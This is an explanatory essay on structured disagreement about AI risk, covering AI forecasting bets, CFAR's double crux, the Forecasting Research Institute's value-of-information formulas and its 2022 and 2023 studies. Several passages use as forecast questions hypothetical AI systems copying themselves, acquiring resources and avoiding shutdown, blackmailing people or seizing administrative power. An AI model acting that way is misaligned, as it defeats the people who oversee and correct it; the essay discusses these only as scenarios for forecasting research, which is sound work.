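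Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about new AI capabilities. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The systems solved the five problems rated from 5 to 25 but not the sixth, which was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had included at least five problems rated 25 or lower. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest by May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI was more impressed by the systems' reliability, since they could submit only one answer to each problem and their five proofs had no logical gaps.

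This supports Christiano's worry that a gold medal would depend partly on luck. With one more hard problem, both systems might have won silver, and Christiano would then have won the bet. Epoch AI was comparing the medals with what AI could do a few months earlier, but they were a huge advance on expectations in 2021. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had predicted in 2021 that AI would solve only 30% of a much easier set of problems by July 2025, and he had thought other forecasters were too optimistic.

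### Did the bet test anything about takeoff?

The medals support Yudkowsky's view of takeoff only if an early gold medal is more likely when takeoff is sudden than when it is smooth. Yudkowsky had doubts about this from the start. When he raised the possibility of a win in 2024, he asked whether Christiano would count it as evidence against his own theory. He could imagine Christiano saying that someone had simply built a model a hundred times larger.

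Christiano's theory does allow fast progress on Olympiad problems. He predicted smooth progress where many people compete to make something valuable, and in 2021 the field of solving Olympiad problems was neither crowded nor profitable. The progress itself also looks fairly smooth. AI went from solving four problems in 2024 to five in 2025, and two companies reached five within days of each other. In Yudkowsky's favour, one could argue that OpenAI described its system as a general reasoning model not built for the contest, and that he had expected people to underestimate such broad ability. But the terms of the bet did not distinguish between general and specialised systems.

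The bet was a better test of how soon powerful AI would arrive. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's vocabulary, a gold medal was more of a red flag than a crux for him, because it would change his mind considerably but he did not expect it. Timing and takeoff speed are easy to confuse here because Christiano expected both a later arrival and a smoother takeoff than Yudkowsky did. Someone could consistently conclude from the medals that AI is coming sooner and still expect the economy to speed up for years before the most dangerous systems exist.

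Christiano had named a more direct test of takeoff. He said that a major AI application would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever idea in a field where few people worked. To bet on this, he and Yudkowsky would have had to agree on how much money made an application major and how many researchers made a field crowded. Christiano said that these quantities mattered, but he and Yudkowsky never settled on figures.

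### Bets between other people

In early 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams before the end of January 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of them, but by March GPT-4 had earned an A on the same exam. Like the Olympiad, the exams gave a clear result, but they tested only how soon AI would reach a certain level.

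Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, made a broader bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage in December 2024. They listed ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of a new film to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage breaks even only if he has a 91% chance of winning, so the stakes are much stronger evidence of his confidence than of Marcus's. Since people can disagree about what deserves a Nobel Prize, a panel of judges will decide.

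Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, bet against an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2026, on terms similar to Christiano's. He and his opponent chose the writer Zvi Mowshowitz to adjudicate if they disagreed about the result. His opponent already expected to win after the silver medal in 2024, and the official grading of Google's solutions a year later left Vassar little to dispute.

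## How do two sides find the question on which their disagreement turns?

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question on which their probabilities differed, but the one they found had little to do with takeoff. Two sides can instead start with the reasons each has for its view and look for a question whose answer would matter to both.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a procedure for this called "double crux". Two people who disagree about a statement, A, look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about and that would change either person's mind about A. The person who believes A would give it up if B turned out to be false, and the other would accept A if B turned out to be true.

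The procedure has five steps, and the first is to find a disagreement. Suppose Ana thinks governments should slow AI development, and Ben thinks they should not. A difference in confidence also counts, for example if one person is 60% sure of something and the other is 90% sure.

The second step is to make the disagreement concrete. "Slow down" could mean anything from a tax to a ban, so Ana and Ben agree to discuss whether the United States should require a licence to train any model larger than today's largest. CFAR recommends arguing about actions and particular cases, and using numbers where possible. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien repeats a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to call something a "serious possibility", but he found they meant anything from 20% to 80%.

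In the third step, Ana and Ben each write down their cruxes before hearing the other's, then compare lists. Ana writes that AI systems may soon escape human control and that companies won't slow down voluntarily. Ben writes that an AI can't survive without people to run its computers and that licences would protect big companies from competition. The first items on the two lists are about the same thing, so Ana and Ben combine them into a single statement that, before 2030, some AI system will be able to copy itself to other computers, pay for them and avoid shutdown. Ana thinks this is likely and Ben does not.

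CFAR calls the fourth step "resonating", which means imagining each answer and checking whether it would change your mind. Ana imagines reaching 2030 without any such system. She may notice that she would still want licences, because somebody could use AI to design a virus. In that case she has a crux that she had not written down. Ben may notice that he would accept licences only if an AI copied itself outside a laboratory, in which case the statement needs rewording.

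Finally, if B is still too far off to check, the two sides look for a statement C that bears on B, and repeat this until they reach something they can look up or test.

CFAR counts finding B as a success even if nobody yet knows whether it is true, because the two people now agree on what would settle their disagreement. It argues that this saves a lot of effort, because in an ordinary argument people hide the weak points of their own position and guess at their opponent's, although each knows best what their own view depends on.

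There is little evidence that double crux works. Sabien says nobody has formally studied it. According to *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, it had hardly spread beyond people close to CFAR, and those who met to practise it often had trouble finding anything to disagree about. One reader of the handbook complained that it encourages people to look for answers in their own heads when they should be reading. He had watched people who knew no medicine use double crux on a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. Ana and Ben could make the same mistake if they debated whether an AI can copy itself but didn't look at any of the tests.

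A more basic problem is that few people's views on AI depend on one statement. CFAR recognises that someone may have eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their mind, and advises them to say so and carry on. But someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% may have no crux in CFAR's sense, only several questions whose answers would raise or lower that estimate.

### Putting numbers on a crux

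The Forecasting Research Institute's version therefore replaces the if-then statements with forecasts. Call the large outcome U (here, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100) and the crux C. Each side states its probability for the crux, P(C), and two conditional forecasts: P(U|C), its probability of catastrophe if the crux resolves yes, and P(U|¬C), its probability if the crux resolves no. Together these fix its overall probability:

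P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(¬C) × P(U|¬C)

FRI asked for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), and calculated P(U|¬C) from them. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 answers, 2% of the total, because they were logically impossible. For example, someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance overall can't also give the crux a 10% chance and catastrophe a 50% chance if the crux happens, because those two numbers imply at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

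The following invented example has overall probabilities close to those of FRI's two groups in 2023.

| | Concerned side | Sceptic | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the crux | 40% | 10% | |
| Catastrophe if yes | 35% | 0.55% | 34.45 |
| Catastrophe if no | 10% | 0.05% | 9.95 |
| Catastrophe overall | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |

The value of information (VOI) is how much a party expects its logarithmic score on the large outcome to improve once it knows the answer to the crux. FRI calculates it with a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

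KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the improvement that someone who now believes p can expect from forecasting p instead of q. FRI uses logarithms to base 10. The value of information is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the party thinks each one is:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(¬C) × KL(P(U|¬C), P(U))

For the concerned side, a yes is worth 0.026 and a no 0.016, so the VOI is 0.4 × 0.026 + 0.6 × 0.016, or about 0.020. For the sceptic it is only about 0.00027, because someone who is 99.9% sure that there will be no catastrophe can't expect to learn much from anything, even an oracle that reveals whether one will happen. FRI therefore also divides each VOI by the value of asking the oracle, which is 0.217 for the concerned side and 0.0034 for the sceptic. Relative to that maximum, the crux is worth 9.3% to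 the concerned side and 7.9% to the sceptic, so it is about equally useful to both.

For the value of discrimination (VOD), FRI measures the disagreement between two parties' probabilities, a and b, by adding the divergence in both directions, KL(a, b) + KL(b, a). This is what the first party would gain by adopting the second's view if the second were right, plus what the second would gain in the opposite case. The VOD is then today's disagreement minus the average disagreement after the answer:

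VOD = D(now) − [w × D(yes) + (1 − w) × D(no)]

The two sides disagree on how likely a yes is, so FRI combines their probabilities into a single weight, w. It converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the square root. The concerned side's odds are 0.4/0.6 and the sceptic's are 0.1/0.9, so the combined odds are 0.27 and w is about 21%. The disagreement is 0.477 now, 0.685 after a yes and 0.233 after a no, so the average afterwards, weighted by w, is 0.330. The VOD is the drop from 0.477 to 0.330, which is 0.147, or 31% of the original disagreement. FRI calls a question with a positive VOD a convergent crux. If the VOD is negative, the two sides can expect to be further apart once they know the answer, and FRI calls the question a divergent crux.

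Such percentages depend on how the gap is measured. With the same 21% weight, the gap in percentage points shrinks from 19.9 to 15.2, a fall of 24% rather than 31%. The concerned side's probability is now 200 times the sceptic's. A no would leave that ratio at 200, while a yes would lower it to 64 even though it would widen the gap in percentage points.

### Each side expects the other to move

The 21% is also a compromise that neither side believes. The concerned side puts the probability at 40%, so it expects the gap to average 0.4 × 34.45 + 0.6 × 9.95 = 19.75 points after the answer, almost unchanged from 19.9. The sceptic puts it at 10% and expects 0.1 × 34.45 + 0.9 × 9.95 = 12.4 points.

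They differ so much because neither side expects its own view to move on average. The concerned side thinks there is a 40% chance that its estimate will rise to 35% and a 60% chance that it will fall to 10%, and the weighted average is its current 20%. The same is true of anyone whose forecasts are consistent, because if you expected next year's evidence to raise your estimate on average, you would already have a reason to raise it. During FRI's 2023 study, one sceptic thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change his forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. He concluded that his forecast might be too low and multiplied it by ten.

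Each side can, however, expect the other to move. The concerned side thinks a yes is four times as likely as the sceptic does, so it expects the sceptic to end up at 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.25% on average, instead of 0.1%. That accounts for the whole 0.15-point reduction. The sceptic expects the concerned side to fall from 20% to 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 10 = 12.5%, a reduction of 7.5 points. In general, the reduction that one side expects is the difference between the two probabilities for the crux, multiplied by how far the answer would move the other side:

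Concerned side: (0.40 − 0.10) × (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.15 points

Sceptic: (0.40 − 0.10) × (35 − 10) = 7.5 points

If both sides gave the crux the same probability, the first bracket would be zero, and neither would expect the gap to shrink. This holds even if the answer would change both their minds a lot, because one answer would bring them closer, the other would drive them apart, and the two possibilities would cancel out. On FRI's logarithmic measure, the expected disagreement can't shrink in this case either, and it usually grows a little. If the concerned side thought the alarming answer less likely than the sceptic did, both would expect the gap to grow.

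A near-term question may be very informative about AI, but if the two sides give similar forecasts on it, the answer will not, in expectation, bring them closer together. They also have to disagree about the near-term question. This condition is hard to meet, which helps to explain why the best crux from FRI's 2023 study was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

VOD does not require a double crux in CFAR's sense. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and Bob is 99% sure that it won't. Alice puts the chance of doom at 60% with or without AGI, while Bob puts it at 60% with AGI and 0.4% without. Learning whether AGI arrives would not change Alice's estimate of doom, yet the question's VOD is 0.52, about 40% of their disagreement, because Bob would raise his estimate to 60% if AGI arrived.

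FRI also calculates how much each side expects the other to learn, by combining one side's probability for the crux with the other's conditional forecasts. In the worked example, the concerned side expects the sceptic to learn more than three times as much from the question as the sceptic expects to. FRI suggests that such differences are an opportunity to bet, since one side thinks the other underestimates how surprised it will be.

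### Do people know what would change their minds?

All these calculations assume that people can predict how they would react to news, and Rosenberg and colleagues found some reasons to doubt that they can. They asked about two AI disasters before 2030, the second larger than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, such disasters were among the events that would worry them most. After about an hour on it, the median participant said the disasters would lower the risk of existential catastrophe from 28.4% to 17%. One participant put the risk after such disasters at 90% and another at 6%.

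Several concerned participants had also said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but a few of them then lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

A conditional forecast can also be hard to interpret. Someone may say that new regulation would make them more worried because they think governments would pass it only if AI had become frightening, not because they think the regulation would do harm. Two people who seem to react differently to the same event may also be imagining different events, a problem that better resolution criteria only partly solve. For example, if the question is about an AI that resists shutdown, a concerned participant might picture one that defeats a government, while a sceptic might picture a laboratory result that only just meets the criteria.

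### Getting better questions from experts

The formulas can rank questions but not produce them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews could. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. Then they asked for events that would raise that probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by some earlier date. The interviewee chose the best one and re-estimated the risk, assuming it had happened. They then looked for a later event, still assuming the first. The result is a "conditional tree", in which each branch shows how the estimated risk changes as events occur.

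The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria, which sometimes took ingenuity. One expert suggested the development of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a concept from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The researchers made this a question about whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such an AI existed. Another question, about AI taking over administrative power, would resolve yes if, for instance, AI systems froze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or kept at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

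Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, and the researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). When questions with later resolution dates were included, nine of the 13 had a higher VOI than every platform question, although one ranked 20th out of 23. The best new question, about whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and society would fail to respond effectively, had an average VOI of 6.34% of the maximum. The figure was 0.28% for the best platform question, about whether OpenAI would solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI.

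The p-value means that, if the two kinds of question were equally informative, a difference at least this large would appear about once in forty such studies. That is reasonable evidence that the interviews helped, but much weaker evidence for the figure of nine, because with only eight forecasters, one person can have a large effect on an average. One forecaster at about 51% and seven at zero would average 6.34%. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were eleven times as informative in the sample, but this difference was not statistically significant.

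The eight were also relatively sceptical superforecasters, who spent no more than a minute on some of their forecasts. The results therefore show what sceptics thought would change their minds. Experts found somewhat different questions informative, especially ones about whether researchers had aligned AI with human intentions, though the samples were too small to conclude much from this. McCaslin and colleagues also developed the percentage measure used in the comparison only after collecting the data.

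The platform questions were also easy to beat, because people forecast on them out of interest in the subjects, and nobody had chosen them for how informative they were about extinction. A harder test would be to give the same experts an hour to write informative questions without the tree. Until the questions resolve, nobody can check whether the forecasters will change their minds as they said they would.

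The direction of the result is still plausible, and the comparison of subjects doesn't depend on eight people's forecasts. About 20% of the new questions were about harm done by AI, compared with 7% of those on the platforms. Nearly half of the platforms' questions were about faster progress. The questions that attract the most forecasters are therefore probably a poor place to start when looking for what experts disagree about.

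In the interviews, experts tended to suggest dramatic but unlikely events, a weakness that bears directly on VOI. The interviewers had asked how much each event would change the expert's estimate, and later wished they had also asked how likely it was. The whole process was also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

### What would faster AI research change?

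In August 2025 METR and FRI published a pilot study that used conditional forecasts on a narrower dispute, about how much AI progress would speed up if AI systems could do AI research. They asked eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely a large acceleration was and what would follow if it happened.

Its main question was whether AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has quadrupled. No single benchmark can compare very different models, so the definition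 relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who judge the models' relative economic value.

The experts' median probability for a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. The participants then gave new forecasts assuming various hypothetical results had come in by 2027. When they assumed that AI systems had done better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5.

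METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The figures support this only if the answer is yes. The superforecasters would go from 8% to 18% after a yes, so to be consistent they would have to go below 8% after a no. The experts' median hardly moved after a yes, which suggests it would hardly move after a no either. In that case, a no would leave the gap slightly wider than it is today. Group medians don't have to follow the rules for one person's probabilities, and individual experts may have changed their forecasts by more than the median did. Calculating the VOD would also require each participant's probability for the result and their forecast without it.

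A second hypothetical result was a score above human level on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. Neither group expected to learn much from this, because many participants already expected it by 2027. An event can be important for AI and still have a low VOI if everyone expects it. In a third hypothetical result, a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts thought this would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

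The groups differed most about what acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a single year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups' forecasts rose when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the absolute gap remained because the relative increases were similar.

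The participants' explanations suggest they were partly imagining different scenarios. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme changes. Kokotajlo and Narayanan had much the same disagreement about what faster AI research would lead to, and measuring the speed of research would not settle it.

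With only 18 participants, these medians are sensitive to who took part, and METR notes that answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The eight experts were also not a representative sample of AI researchers, since only one had a doctorate in computer science. The gap between 0.5% and 18% is probably too large to be explained by the choice of participants, but the change from 8% to 18% could easily look different with another ten superforecasters. METR recommends finding out why the groups disagree so strongly about the effects on society before repeating the survey with more people.

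## Does long, structured argument bring the two sides closer?

METR surveyed its participants without requiring them to argue with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice organised long arguments between people with opposed views of AI risk, in a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller project in 2023. Both times the two sides finished nearly as far apart as they started.

### The 2022 tournament

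The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered 59 questions about dangers such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI reverses the two numbers. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk.

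Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. FRI rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to persuade each other of things that were true.

FRI could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions instead. Participants predict what other forecasters will say and score better the closer they get. This encourages them to find out how the other group thinks, but it does not reward them for being right about 2100. If all the forecasters share a mistake, participants score best by predicting that mistake.

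After four months, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The groups' estimates of the total risk from all causes also differed, but by a smaller factor. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists 6% for extinction and 20% for catastrophe among the experts, and 1% and 9% among the superforecasters. Few people changed their minds. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks, which could mean that better forecasters are more sceptical. It could also mean that superforecasters, who gave lower estimates anyway, have more practice at guessing what forecasters will say.

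Several participants thought the format was to blame. In Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the superforecaster Peter McCluskey complained that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that participants' efforts to persuade each other were spread too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while answering dozens of other questions.

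### Eight weeks of argument

FRI designed the 2023 project partly to test these objections, with fewer people, one subject and much more contact between opponents. It recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had impressed FRI's researchers or other participants with their reasoning. For the concerned group, FRI wanted eleven people it expected to put the chance above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

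The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. As extra preparation, FRI asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays, which argue that AI could decide humanity's long-term future within decades. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The two groups argued on a private forum, and FRI's staff moderated about 35 one-hour video calls between opponents.

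At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. Eight weeks later the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The gap shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, not counting one who only corrected a typing error, and four lowered theirs. The sceptics' mean fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%.

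Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Only one gave a reason that sounds like something learned from an argument, saying they now better understood how often other species died out after humans arose. Three cited growing attention from governments and the public, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out and the news was full of AI. One of these three halved a forecast of 60%. Another participant had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that stopped short of one, and the last gave no reason. There was no comparison group that followed the same news without taking part, so nobody can say how much the arguing contributed.

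Rosenberg and colleagues consider four reasons the groups might still have disagreed: they had not engaged properly with each other, they expected different things in the near term, they expected different things in the long term, or they disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

### Did they understand each other?

When the project ended, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants gave much the same list when they summarised the sceptics' case. The sceptics also summarised the concerned participants' case well, citing the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its developers want, and the commercial pressure on companies to be careless.

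The sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the important claim that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, which came first in the group's own list. It instead included an argument for taking precautions against unlikely but extreme dangers. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed the omission.

Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not. Some people on both sides still thought their opponents had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that poor engagement explains the continued disagreement. That seems fair, since few people who dismiss AI risk have spent 80 hours on the arguments for it. But someone can state an argument correctly without seeing why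 anyone finds it convincing, and FRI accepts that deeper understanding might take longer.

### Would events before 2030 change their minds?

The participants and FRI's researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI collected quick forecasts on the 33 most promising. The best one for bringing people together was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. When FRI compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, two versions of this question were the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. No other question was the best for more than seven.

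FRI illustrates its effect with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they did not, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would go down to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities and Yael thought 31.5%, which FRI combines into 22%. Using that figure, the gap would fall on average by about 1 point, to 21.7. FRI reports a slightly larger reduction of 1.22 points, or 5.35%, apparently because it measured the percentage on its logarithmic scale and then applied it to the original gap.

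Most of this small convergence would come from the more likely outcome, in which evaluators have not found these abilities by 2030 and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried. Finding them would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. A positive finding would also move some pairs further apart, because a few concerned participants said it would reassure them that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

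The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far any question could be expected to move them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1%. FRI also did not ask what people would think if several alarming things happened together, which might change their views far more than any single event would.

Some of the most popular topics in discussions of AI were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4% until 2030, or if AI wrote published review articles and bestselling apps. For both groups, the most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to give extinction at least a 5% chance, and for the concerned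 group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If the researchers did so, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not move. For one typical pair, FRI expected this question to increase the disagreement by about 10%.

People may have assumed that only strong new evidence could change the minds of those whose judgement they trusted, and were probably not saying that they would copy their colleagues. But they did not assume the same of the other side's experts, which makes it hard for either side's experts to settle the dispute.

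### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about when, or whether, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics saying it would never happen.

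The sceptics thought the remaining few per cent of tasks might stay important for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. They expected robots to develop more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, either because it cost too much or because they decided not to. The concerned group put this chance at 4%. They thought an AI could act in the physical world by paying or blackmailing people, and that once AI matched human researchers it would speed up its own development.

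At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The medians were as follows.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
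| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. (The sceptics' first three figures total nearly 40%, not 30%, which can happen when the figures are medians of separate answers.) *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, highlights the result as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe.

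The two groups agreed much less than the two totals suggest. Most of the concerned group's probability falls before 2100 and most of the sceptics' falls later, so they would still disagree about how urgently governments should act. They also had different outcomes in mind. The sceptics' medians for the three ways in which AI might cause extinction by 2100 add up to 0.06%, compared with 15.5% for the concerned group. But the sceptics gave a higher median probability that people would misuse AI and make human life much worse by 2100, at 4% compared with 2%. Forecasters also risk nothing by making predictions for the year 3023, since they will never be held accountable for them.

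The sceptics did not think AI was harmless. One called a 1% risk "a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance than to a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die.

Different expectations about economic growth were less useful. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. But across the two groups, ten people said such growth would make them more worried about existential catastrophe, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would be evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people could control powerful AI.

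### What counts as an extraordinary claim?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. To the concerned group, the extraordinary claim was that humans would keep surviving alongside something more intelligent, and they cited the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents.

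A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described the difference as one between "default success" and "default failure". If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with an even chance, the risk is about 3%. If survival requires five such things to go right, the risk is about 97%. Both calculations are correct, so people who agree on the odds of every step can still disagree about the risk because they assume different defaults. The point that the sceptics left out of their summary therefore matters. They had understood why the concerned group worried about particular steps, but perhaps not why it put the burden of proof on survival.

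The groups also differed in how much they trusted theory. The concerned participants gave weight to arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics preferred historical comparisons and thought that events usually turn out more complicated than theory predicts.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the other three, because it consists mainly of FRI's observations about what people wrote and said. One reader of its summary pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments in general or only when they are about AI. If the group trusts them only about AI, the disagreement may reflect special pleading rather than a difference in worldview. FRI wants to test this in other debates. It also suspects that the two groups differ in personality, since the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and spent more time on each question.

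Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, with Harrison Durland and Otto Kuusela as additional authors. The new title leads with belief updating, and the subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, where the earlier version referred to its "potential and pitfalls". Peer review adds some assurance about the methods, but the sample is still 22 people chosen for their disagreement, which limits how representative it is.

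### Were the arguments weak, or the audience?

One reader of FRI's summary concluded that the arguments for AI risk are probably not good enough. He reasoned that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If intelligent people with an excellent forecasting record remain unconvinced by one, he took that as a strong sign that it is wrong too. He also thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because its members are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by admitting that the risk is 2% rather than 0.1%. He would have drawn a different conclusion if the superforecasters had moved to even 1 or 2%.

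Another reader replied that the concerned group has to make longer arguments because it is predicting a break with the past. A sceptic only has to point out that nothing like this has happened before. This explains why the arguments are long but, as the first reader answered, it does not make them more reliable.

A better reply is that FRI selected sceptics who had already resisted these arguments. They had spent months in the 2022 tournament and still gave extinction less than a 1% chance, so FRI would not have picked anyone the tournament had persuaded to go higher. Their failure to move in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence against the arguments than if FRI had chosen superforecasters at random. The sceptics' arguments also seem to have had little effect on the concerned group. Five of its eleven members did not lower their estimates, and three of the six who did were reacting to events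 outside the project.

People on the concerned side can argue that generalist forecasters underrate unprecedented events. Superforecasters earned their reputation on mostly geopolitical questions, where the past is a good guide. Rosenberg and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades. The sceptics also make very little allowance for their method being wrong. Someone who saw a 5% chance that the concerned group's way of thinking and its 20% estimate were correct would have to put the risk at 1% or more. The median sceptic put it at 0.12%, which implies less than a 1% chance that the concerned group is correct.

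The sceptics could answer that people who make such allowances for every alarming theory will spend their lives worrying about things that don't happen. One of them cited the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. Some evidence also suggests that both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. Such errors make very low estimates of AI's abilities less credible, but they are little help in judging whether capable AI would kill everyone.

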